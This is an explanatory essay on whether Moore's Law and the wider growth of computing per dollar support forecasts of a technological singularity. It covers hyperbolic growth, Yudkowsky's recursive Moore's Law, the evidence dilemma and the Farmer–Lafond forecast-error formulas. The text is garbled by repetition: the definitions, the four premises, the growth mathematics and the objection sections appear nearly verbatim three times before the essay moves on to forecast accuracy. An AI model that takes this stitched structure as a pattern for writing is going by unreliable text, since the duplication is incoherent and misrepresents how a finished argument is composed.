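# Extrapolating Moore's Law to a Technological Singularity

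## What is the argument from Moore's Law to a singularity, and what is the objection?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors and other components on an integrated circuit, or silicon chip, doubles at a steady interval. It describes a trend in manufacturing, not a law of nature. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number would double every year for the next ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to about two years, which means growth of about 41 percent a year.

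People who use Moore's Law to forecast the distant future usually mean a broader trend, the growth in how much computation an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. That amount has also doubled repeatedly, across several kinds of hardware, some of them older than the chip. This growth is called the computing trend here because component counts and computation per dollar can grow at different rates. A chip may have more transistors without running a given program faster, or may run it faster with the same number because its design is better. The often-quoted doubling time of eighteen months comes from confusing the two measures. David House, Moore's colleague at Intel, was estimating chip performance, whereas Moore was counting components.

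A technological singularity is a predicted rupture in history caused by runaway technological change, usually through machines that exceed human intelligence. The blog post *anticipating the singularity* (2008) says that the persistent growth of computing power leads writers, most famously the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, to keep predicting a fairly imminent singularity.

### What people mean by "singularity"

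The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, in the simplest case by going to infinity. In Kurzweil's use, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, the function is the rate of progress. Hardly anyone takes this literally, to mean that progress will become infinitely fast on a particular date. When a model of something physical produces an infinite value, the sensible conclusion is that the model has stopped applying and that something it does not describe happens instead.

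In a looser sense, a singularity is a rupture in history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this sense to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said in conversation that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, published on the idea in 1983. The philosopher Max More, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, credits Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularising the term, and adds that Vinge's usage leaves its exact definition open.

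The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a machine better than itself, which could then build a better one still. Unlike a bare prediction of rupture, Good's idea specifies a mechanism.

Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping conceptions of the singularity, some of which conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends present trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman machines, which conflicts with both Good's sudden upswing and Vinge's view that nobody can foresee what follows. Usage has become looser since. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the singularity was under way, but he described it as part of one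 exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which involves neither an infinity nor a clean break. For a forecast about history, the sense that matters is the rupture, and the question is whether anything in the record of computing gives reason to expect one.

### The argument in four premises

In its plainest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Computing power per dollar has doubled at a fairly steady interval for decades.
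2. It will go on doubling at about that pace for decades more.
3. At some level of computing power, machines match human intelligence.
4. Once they do, technological change becomes so fast, or so strange, that it amounts to a rupture in history.

So a singularity is coming, at roughly the date when the trend line crosses the level in premise 3.

Premise 1 rests on measurement. Premise 2 is trend extrapolation, a forecast that continues a past pattern without a model of what causes it. In a 2012 essay proposing a counterfactual resiliency test for noncausal models, Stuart Armstrong notes that such forecasts are common in many fields, can be quite accurate, and are most useful where the underlying causes are uncertain or disputed. But a forecaster who cannot explain why a trend holds has no basis for saying when it will stop.

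Premises 2 and 3 together give the date. Suppose a fixed budget now buys an amount of computation C, human-level machines need an amount H, and the amount the budget buys doubles every D years. The budget will then buy H in D × log₂(H/C) years. If H is a thousand times C, that is about ten doublings, or twenty years at two years each. If the estimate of H is a thousand times too low, the forecast slips by only another twenty years. I suspect many readers find the argument persuasive mainly because such a large error in H changes the date so little.

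## What is the argument from Moore's Law to a singularity, and what is the objection?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on an integrated circuit, the piece of silicon that carries a computer's transistors and wiring, doubles at a steady interval. It is a regularity in manufacturing, not a law of nature. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that the number would double every year, but only for the next ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to about two years, which means growth of about 41 percent a year.

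People who use Moore's Law to forecast the distant future usually mean the growth in how much computation an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. That amount has also doubled repeatedly, across several kinds of hardware, some of them older than the chip. This is the computing trend. It needs its own name because component counts and computation per dollar can change independently. A chip may carry more transistors without running a given program faster, and a better design may run it faster with the same number. The often-quoted doubling time of eighteen months comes from confusing component counts with chip performance. David House, Moore's colleague at Intel, estimated it for performance, whereas Moore was counting components.

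A technological singularity is a predicted rupture in history caused by runaway technological change, usually through machines that exceed human intelligence. The blog post *anticipating the singularity* (2008) attributes writers' repeated predictions of a fairly imminent singularity, most famously those of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, to the persistent growth of computing power.

### What people mean by "singularity"

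The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, most simply by going to infinity. In Kurzweil's use, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, the function is the rate of progress. Hardly anyone takes this literally, which would mean infinitely fast progress on a particular date. When a model of something physical produces an infinite value, the sensible conclusion is that the model has stopped applying and that something it does not describe happens instead.

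In a looser sense, a singularity is a rupture in history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this sense to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said in conversation that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The computer scientist and science fiction author Vernor Vinge took up the idea in print in 1983. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the philosopher Max More credits Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularising the term, and says Vinge's own usage leaves the exact definition open.

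The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Unlike a bare prediction of rupture, his idea includes a mechanism. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a still better one.

Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping conceptions of the singularity, some of which are in tension. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends present trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman machines, which is hard to reconcile with either Good's sudden upswing or Vinge's view that nobody can foresee what follows. The term is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the singularity was under way, but described it as part of one exponential curve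 with no decisive tipping point. That usage involves neither an infinity nor a clean break. The sense that matters for a forecast about history is the rupture, and the question is whether the record of computing gives any grounds to expect one.

### The argument in four premises

In its plainest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Computing power per dollar has doubled at a fairly steady interval for decades.
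2. It will go on doubling at about that pace for decades more.
3. At some level of computing power, machines match human intelligence.
4. Once they do, technological change becomes so fast, or so strange, that it amounts to a rupture in history.

So a singularity is coming, at or soon after the date when the trend line crosses the level in premise 3.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement. Premise 2 is trend extrapolation, a forecast that continues a past pattern without a model of what causes it. In a 2012 essay proposing a counterfactual resiliency test for noncausal models, Stuart Armstrong notes that such forecasts are common in many fields, can be quite accurate, and are particularly useful where the causes are uncertain or in dispute. But without an account of why a trend holds, a forecaster cannot explain when it will stop.

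The date comes from premises 2 and 3 together. If a fixed budget now buys an amount of computation C, human-level machines need an amount H, and the doubling time is D years, then the budget will buy H in D × log₂(H/C) years. If H is a thousand times C, that is about ten doublings, or twenty years at two years each. If the true H is a thousand times larger still, the date moves back by only another twenty years. This tolerance for error is a large part of the argument's appeal, since nobody knows precisely how much computation a mind takes. The forecast is much more sensitive to errors in premise 2. If the doubling time is four years, the twenty years become forty, and if doubling stops too early, the budget never buys enough computation.

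The argument depends most on premise 4, which the data support least. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) examines what would happen to the economy if computing simply kept improving, which is compatible with either explosive growth or near-stagnation. In communications, where digital technology became dominant, the rate of technical progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent. If a steadily growing share of the economy made the same shift, a few years at that rate would make most current economic calculations irrelevant, even if the result was not exactly Kurzweil's singularity. (Ten years at 70 percent is growth of about 200-fold.) If the sectors that computers barely affect determined the overall growth rate instead, the economy would probably almost stop growing.

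### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a trend can reach a singularity in the mathematical sense depends on its shape. Write x for the quantity that grows, x₀ for its starting value, t for time and k for a positive constant. Exponential growth obeys

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x(t) = x₀·e^(kt).

The percentage growth rate is always k, every doubling takes the same time (0.69/k), and x is finite at every date. With a logarithmic vertical axis the curve is a straight line, so it has no "knee" where growth suddenly takes off. The apparent knee on an ordinary graph moves when the scale of the axes changes.

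Hyperbolic growth adds a small change to the exponent:

dx/dt = kx^(1+b), with b > 0.

Now the percentage growth rate is k·x^b, which rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x^(1+b) and integrating gives x^(−b) = x₀^(−b) − bkt. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

t = 1/(b·k·x₀^b),

and at that moment x is infinite. This is the finite-time singularity that people have in mind when they use the word strictly.

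With x₀ = 1, k = 0.03 and b = 0.5, both curves start at 1 and initially grow at 3 percent a year.

| Year | Exponential curve | Hyperbolic curve | Growth rate of the hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3% a year |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.3% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 100 | 30% |
| 66 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 300% |
| 66.7 | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

For the first twenty years, an observer with slightly noisy data could hardly tell the two apart. Over many doublings the difference becomes obvious, because with b = 0.5 each doubling takes only 71 percent as long as the one before. After ten doublings, a doubling would take about a thirtieth as long as it did at first.

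Moore's Law has run through far more than ten doublings, and the interval between them did not shrink in this way. Moore had to lengthen it. The steady pace that makes the law useful for planning is evidence against the one kind of growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil claims that technology as a whole grows faster than a plain exponential, following a "double" exponential in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. That curve is also finite at every date.

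Steady doubling needs an added assumption, such as positive feedback, to produce an infinity. Yudkowsky had once sketched a "Recursive Moore's Law", in which the feedback comes from machines taking over the work of improving machines. If each doubling of speed takes eighteen months of work as the machines experience it, the first takes eighteen calendar months, the next takes nine because the machines now work twice as fast, the next takes four and a half, and the infinite series ends after thirty-six months. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, told readers not to take this as a technical argument, because nothing justifies assuming that the eighteen-month doubling continues endlessly or that AIs would have the same abilities and the same doubling time. He meant it to illustrate positive feedback, which it does well.

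### The objection

The objection to the four-premise argument is a dilemma about evidence. If the evidence is the narrow trend, it is well measured but covers one industry over some decades. It supports a forecast about that industry for a while longer, but gives little reason to expect a break in the whole of human history. If the evidence is instead a pattern running through all of history, with computing as its latest stretch, it would be broad enough to bear on the conclusion, but someone has to show that the pattern exists.

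Fisher and Severini point to *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. By their account, Suleyman treats growth in computer hardware as evidence of a larger pattern of exponential growth in technology, and says this larger pattern will continue indefinitely. The step from hardware to technology in general is easy to miss because the chip figures are solid, but nobody has measured the larger pattern in the same way.

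Fisher and Severini describe a similar extrapolation by the historian Henry Adams in 1904. Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and arrived at a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. He later extended the law to thought itself, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. One premature forecast does not discredit every later one. The growth in coal was real, but Adams inferred too much from it.

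Both halves of the dilemma appear in an online forum debate about whether a civilisation of very fast machine minds would bother to colonise space. One participant saw no reason for acceleration ever to stop, since it had been the pattern throughout history, from the first particles through galaxies and life to civilisation. This participant proposed that change grows as 1/(B − t) for some future date B, which is the hyperbolic curve with b = 1. An opponent replied that some technological trends, including Moore's Law, would stop too soon for such predictions to work. Someone else parodied the first argument by saying that S-shaped growth, which speeds up and then levels off, has also been the pattern throughout history, so there is no reason for that to stop either.

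The critics then challenged the pattern itself. It rests on a list of great events that includes cave paintings, the births of religious founders and the formation of the Milky Way, and they asked what quantity was supposed to be growing. The defender granted that there is no accepted method for choosing the events, but thought the differences between lists were trivial compared with the overall trend. This concession is substantial, because if the acceleration partly reflects which events people living now find worth listing, the curve cannot be used to date anything.

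An argument about Moore's Law in the same debate seems to me the better one.

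## What is the argument from Moore's Law to a singularity, and what is the objection?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on an integrated circuit, a piece of silicon that carries transistors and wiring, doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put the interval at one year in a 1965 forecast that covered only the next ten years. In 1975 he lengthened it to about two years, which means growth of about 41 percent a year. Moore's Law is a regularity in manufacturing, not a law of nature.

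People who use Moore's Law to forecast the distant future usually mean something broader, the amount of computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. This amount has also doubled repeatedly, across several kinds of hardware, some of them older than the chip. This is the computing trend, and it needs its own name because component counts and computation per dollar can change independently. A chip may have more transistors without running a given program faster, and a better design may run the program faster with the same number of transistors. The often-quoted doubling time of eighteen months comes from a similar confusion. David House, Moore's colleague at Intel, was estimating chip performance, whereas Moore was counting components.

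A technological singularity is a predicted rupture in history caused by runaway technological change, usually through machines that exceed human intelligence. The blog post *anticipating the singularity* (2008) says that the persistent growth of computing power leads writers, most famously the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, to keep predicting a fairly imminent singularity.

### What people mean by "singularity"

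The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, most simply by going to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in Kurzweil's use, the function is the rate of progress. Hardly anyone takes this literally, as a claim that progress will become infinitely fast on a particular date. When a model of something physical produces an infinite value, the sensible conclusion is that the model no longer applies and that something it does not describe happens instead.

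In a looser sense, a singularity is a rupture in history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this sense to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said in conversation that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, took up the idea in print in 1983. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the philosopher Max More credits Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularising the term, and adds that Vinge's usage leaves the exact definition open.

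The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a machine better than itself, which could then build a better one still. Unlike a bare prediction of rupture, Good's idea includes a mechanism.

Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping conceptions of the singularity, some of which conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends present trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman machines, which is hard to reconcile with either Good's sudden upswing or Vinge's view that nobody can foresee what follows. The term is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the singularity was under way, but described it as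 part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. A singularity in that sense involves neither an infinity nor a clean break. The sense that matters for a forecast about history is the rupture, and the question is whether the record of computing gives any grounds to expect one.

### The argument in four premises

In its plainest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Computing power per dollar has doubled at a fairly steady interval for decades.
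2. It will go on doubling at about that pace for decades more.
3. At some level of computing power, machines match human intelligence.
4. Once they do, technological change becomes so fast, or so strange, that it amounts to a rupture in history.

So a singularity is coming, at or soon after the date when the trend line crosses the level in premise 3.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement. Premise 2 is trend extrapolation, a forecast that continues a past pattern without a model of what causes it. In a 2012 essay proposing a counterfactual resiliency test for noncausal models, Stuart Armstrong notes that such forecasts are common in many fields, can be quite accurate, and are particularly useful where the causes are uncertain or in dispute. But without a model of the causes, a forecaster has no basis for saying when the trend will stop.

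The date comes from premises 2 and 3 together. If a fixed budget now buys an amount of computation C, human-level machines need an amount H, and the doubling time is D years, then the same budget will buy H in D × log₂(H/C) years. If H is a thousand times C, that is about ten doublings, or twenty years at two years each. If the true H is a thousand times larger still, the date is only another twenty years later. This is a large part of the argument's appeal, since nobody knows precisely how much computation a mind takes. The forecast is much more sensitive to errors in premise 2. If the doubling time grows to four years, the twenty years become forty, and if doubling stops before computation reaches H, the date never arrives.

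The argument depends most on premise 4, which the data support least. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) considers what steady progress in computing would do to the economy, and the same progress is compatible with two very different outcomes. In communications, where digital technology took over, the rate of technical progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent. If a steadily growing share of the economy did the same, a few years at that rate would make most current economic calculations irrelevant, even if the result was not exactly Kurzweil's singularity. (Ten years at 70 percent is growth of about 200-fold.) If instead the sectors that computers barely affect set the pace, the economy would probably come close to standing still.

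### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a trend can reach a singularity in the mathematical sense depends on its shape. Write x for the quantity that grows, x₀ for its starting value, t for time and k for a positive constant. Exponential growth obeys

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x(t) = x₀·e^(kt).

The percentage growth rate is always k, so every doubling takes the same time (about 0.69/k), and x is finite at every date. The curve has no "knee" where it suddenly takes off. The position of the apparent knee on an ordinary graph depends on the scale of the axes, and with a logarithmic vertical axis the curve is a straight line.

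Hyperbolic growth needs only a small change to the exponent:

dx/dt = kx^(1+b), with b > 0.

Now the percentage growth rate is k·x^b, which rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x^(1+b) and integrating gives x^(−b) = x₀^(−b) − bkt. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

t = 1/(b·k·x₀^b),

and at that moment x is infinite.

With x₀ = 1, k = 0.03 and b = 0.5, both curves start at 1 and initially grow at 3 percent a year.

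| Year | Exponential curve | Hyperbolic curve | Growth rate of the hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3% a year |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.3% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 100 | 30% |
| 66 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 300% |
| about 67 | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

For the first twenty years, the two would be hard to tell apart in slightly noisy data. The difference becomes obvious over many doublings, because with b = 0.5 each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. After ten doublings, the interval would be about a thirtieth of its starting length.

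Moore's Law has run through far more than ten doublings, but the interval between them did not keep shrinking, as it would have to for growth to reach infinity by a finite date. Moore had to lengthen it. The steadiness that makes the law useful for planning is evidence against that kind of growth. In *the law of accelerating returns*, Kurzweil claims that technology as a whole grows faster than a plain exponential, following a "double" exponential in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Even a double exponential is finite at every date.

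Steady doubling doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, so the argument needs another assumption. Yudkowsky had once sketched a "Recursive Moore's Law", in which machines take over the work of improving machines. Suppose each doubling of speed takes eighteen months of work as the machines experience it. The first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the next takes nine because the machines now work twice as fast, the next takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings are complete within thirty-six months. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, told readers not to take this as a technical argument, because nothing justifies assuming that the eighteen-month doubling would continue forever or that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time. He meant it to illustrate positive feedback, which is what produces the infinity.

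### The objection

The objection to the four-premise argument is a dilemma about evidence. If the evidence is Moore's Law alone, it is well measured but covers one industry over several decades. It supports a forecast about that industry for some time longer, but gives little reason to expect a break in the whole of human history. If the evidence is a pattern running through all of history, with computing as its latest stage, it would be broad enough to bear on the conclusion, but someone has to show that the pattern exists.

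It is easy to move from a claim about computer hardware to one about technology in general without noticing. Fisher and Severini find this move in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. On their reading, Suleyman argues that growth in hardware points to a larger pattern of exponential growth in technology, which will continue indefinitely. The hardware figures are solid, but there are no comparable measurements to support the broader claim.

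Fisher and Severini recount an earlier extrapolation of this kind. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and arrived at a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. He later extended the law to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. One bad forecast does not discredit every later one, but Adams did infer too much from the growth in coal, which was real.

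Both halves of the dilemma appear in an online forum debate about whether a civilisation of very fast machine minds would bother to colonise space. One participant saw no reason for acceleration ever to stop, since it had been the pattern over all of history, from the first particles through galaxies and life to civilisation. This participant proposed that in recent stretches of that history the pace of change grew as 1/(B − t) for some future date B, which is the hyperbolic shape with b = 1. An opponent replied that some technological trends, including Moore's Law, would stop too soon for such predictions to work. Someone also parodied the argument for endless acceleration by saying that S-shaped growth, which speeds up and then levels off, has been the pattern over all of history too, and asking why that should ever stop.

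The critics then questioned the pattern itself. It rests on a list of great events that includes cave paintings, the births of religious founders and the formation of the Milky Way, and they asked what quantity was supposed to be growing. The defender granted that there is no accepted method for drawing up the correct list, but thought the differences between lists were trivial compared with the overall trend. The concession is substantial, because if the acceleration partly reflects which events people living now find worth listing, the curve is a poor way to date anything.

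A less prominent point from the same debate is a stronger objection to premise 2. Suppose engineers can explain why a trend has held, and the explanation also implies a point where it must end. Then the past figures fit the hypothesis that the trend will end there exactly as well as the hypothesis that something unknown will carry it further. However long the record is, it cannot support the second hypothesis over the first, so the second needs other grounds to be plausible.

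Even if this objection succeeds, a singularity could still come, but chip statistics would be no reason to expect one. The defender also may not need a pattern in history. Fisher and Severini think that anyone who expects human-level AI soon, and expects it to transform society, must argue, among other things, that the historical process stays relatively unchanged over the long term. A defender who can point to a cause may not have to argue this.

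Defenders have three main replies. Kurzweil answers that technology does have a long historical pattern, the law of accelerating returns, in which each stage of an evolutionary process builds the tools for the next. He insists that his case does not rest on Moore's Law alone. Others look for the pattern in economic history, where the growth of population and output has sped up over thousands of years. According to the feedback argument, which does not depend on a historical pattern, machines able to improve machines would speed up their own improvement. The size of that speedup depends on what Yudkowsky calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

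## How many decades ahead can a Moore's Law forecast reach?

Moore forecast ten years ahead in 1965 because *Electronics* magazine had asked him to. He estimated how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the chip's cost over more of them, but it also raises the chance of a fault, which can ruin the whole chip. The best number at the time was about 50. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He called the rate of increase over the longer term "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason why it should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years.

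Moore had very little data. An internal version of the paper had a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the published line ran from a single transistor of 1959 to a chip with about sixty components that was still in Fairchild's laboratory.

The forecast turned out well. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years instead of the predicted ten, so the forecast was too high by a factor of two, or about a year early. The 1975 figure makes the forecast look a little better than it should. It came from a memory chip built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which store data as packets of electric charge, and Intel gave up on CCD memories after its first product.

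By then Moore had worked out where the growth came from. *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) breaks down the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip implied by annual doubling since 1959. Chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had raised component density about 32-fold, which together explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant squeezing out wasted space. The CCD chip had almost no wasted space left, so he thought cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most. Once those gains ran out, he expected doubling to slow to about every two years by the end of the decade.

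Moore correctly predicted the new rate but not when it would start. He later explained that he had expected CCD memories to keep up the annual doubling for another five years, but radiation from their packaging corrupted the stored data, and growth slowed immediately. The slower pace lasted for decades. Transistor counts on the largest commercial microprocessors grew 41 percent a year from 1971 to 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*.

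Another extrapolation in the 1975 paper was less accurate. Moore said that silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were growing about as fast as the chips and would probably continue to grow. A colleague at Intel later pointed out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. In 2006 the industry was using wafers about 12 inches across. Component counts and wafer sizes had both grown steadily up to 1975, and the curves alone did not show which would keep growing at the same pace.

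Expert judgement was no more reliable. Moore recalled a 1964 panel at which one executive forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates (the basic circuits of a computer) a year in about ten years, another forecast 250,000 gates per wafer, and a third forecast a cost of $10 per wafer. Together, these forecasts imply that the entire industry would spend $30,000 a year on manufacturing. The output forecast, which Moore had thought the most perceptive of the three, was the most wrong because it was far too low.

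### How forecast errors grow

One successful forecast is weak evidence that the method works. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested it on the unit costs of dozens of technologies. They used "Moore's law" for any cost that falls at a steady percentage rate. Here, "Moore's Law" refers only to chips, and "constant-rate forecast" refers to this kind of extrapolation.

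Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In this random walk, progress after a bad year resumes from the worse position, so uncertainty accumulates even if the forecaster knows the average rate exactly. The more familiar approach fits a straight line and treats departures from it as scatter, so a bad year has no effect on later ones.

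In practice the forecaster has to estimate the rate from m yearly changes. The variance of that estimate is K²/m, and over a horizon of τ years it contributes K²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast. The shocks still to come contribute K²τ. In total,

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. Beyond that, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the rate, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

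Farmer and Lafond make two corrections. Because the forecaster must also estimate K, they multiply the expected squared error by (m−1)/(m−3). This barely matters with 40 years of data but doubles the squared error with five. The other correction is for autocorrelation, the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. If a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year, the expression τ + τ²/m becomes

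[−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

At their preferred value, θ = 0.63, this nearly doubles the variance at long horizons.

They tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates with only the data available then. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

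The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to close that gap, so the formula matches the overall size of the errors partly because it was fitted to them. But a single value of θ also fitted nearly all of the 20 horizons. Longer records gave better forecasts, as expected if the underlying rates are stable. Beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast, although there are fewer data at those horizons.

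The choice of technologies probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil and nuclear power, whose cost rose. They identified these from the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The hindcasts therefore measure how well constant-rate forecasts work for technologies that went on to improve. Someone choosing a promising technology in advance also faces the risk that it won't improve.

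### A worked example

The formula also applies to a rising quantity, such as computing power per dollar. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the drift is ln 2 / 2, or 0.347 a year. With a 40-year record (m = 40) and shocks of K = 0.2, the variance at a ten-year horizon is 0.04 × (10 + 2.5) = 0.5. The standard deviation is therefore 0.71, which is a factor of two in computing power. Dividing 0.71 by the drift gives an error of about two years in the forecast date.

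| Horizon | Typical error in computing power | Typical error in the date | Date error with both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | factor of 2 | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 20 years | factor of 3 | 3.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 40 years | factor of 6 | 5.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 80 years | factor of 22 | 8.9 years | 12.6 years |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation, so roughly a third of forecasts would miss by more.

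Eighty years at this pace is forty doublings, or a trillionfold increase, yet the expected error in the date is only about a decade. Steep growth again keeps the error small, since a 22-fold error is only four and a half doublings, or about nine years of growth. For a given record and horizon, the error in the date depends on the ratio of K to the drift, which is 0.58 in the example. Farmer and Lafond's estimates imply ratios of 0.48 for transistors, 0.55 for hard disks, 0.84 for DRAM (the standard memory chip) and 1.5 for solar modules. The example is reasonable for computing hardware, if slightly optimistic for memory. Solar dates are much less certain. Although module prices had fallen by about 10 percent a year for decades, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

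Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast can now be compared with later data. They started from $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their rate of decline implies about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical 2023 module cost of $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was about 30 percent too high, well within the factor of two or so that the formula allows at ten years. This is only one technology, but they published the forecast before the outcome was known, which is a stronger test than a hindcast.

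### The same formula on Moore's own record

In 1965 Moore had about six yearly changes, and his line had a drift of ln 2, or 0.69 a year. Six changes are too few for a good estimate of K, so we again assume 0.2. At ten years the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.8, or a year and a half in the date. Correcting for the small sample raises this to about two years, and correcting for autocorrelation raises it to two and a half, though both corrections are rough with so little data. Moore's forecast was good, missing by about one year, but an error of that size is unremarkable for a steep trend over one decade.

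Moore never extended his 1965 line by fifty years, but doing so shows error that the formula leaves out. Starting from 64 components and doubling every year gives 72 quadrillion components on a chip in 2015. The largest microprocessor in the Computer History Museum's figures for that year had 8 billion transistors, about nine million times fewer. The line reaches 8 billion in 1992, 23 years too early. For a fifty-year forecast, the formula gives a typical error of 6 years, or nearly 11 with both corrections.

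Most of that miss comes from the change of slope in 1975. A forecaster who started again that year from about 33,000 components (nine doublings from 64) and used a two-year doubling time would have predicted 34 billion for 2015, which was about four years early. This comparison benefits from hindsight about the new rate, and it mixes memory chips with microprocessors. Still, for the same industry, a forty-year forecast from 1975 would have been very good, while a fifty-year forecast from only ten years earlier was useless. Mollick (2006) finds it curious that people praise Moore's Law as "the only stable ruler" for companies when Moore had to revise it after just ten years.

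### Does progress depend on time or on production?

A constant-rate forecast assumes that progress depends only on time. The main alternative is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 based on the costs of building aircraft. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

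In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six such formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with the constant-rate formula close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. For the other five, the square root of the logarithmic error grew at a similar rate, about 2.5 percent a year. The choice of technology made about ten times as much difference as the choice of formula.

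Devendra Sahal explained the near-tie in 1979. Suppose cost falls as e^(−at) while cumulative production grows as e^(gt). Eliminating t makes cost proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. In almost every case Nagy and colleagues examined, production had grown roughly exponentially, so the data could hardly distinguish the two laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

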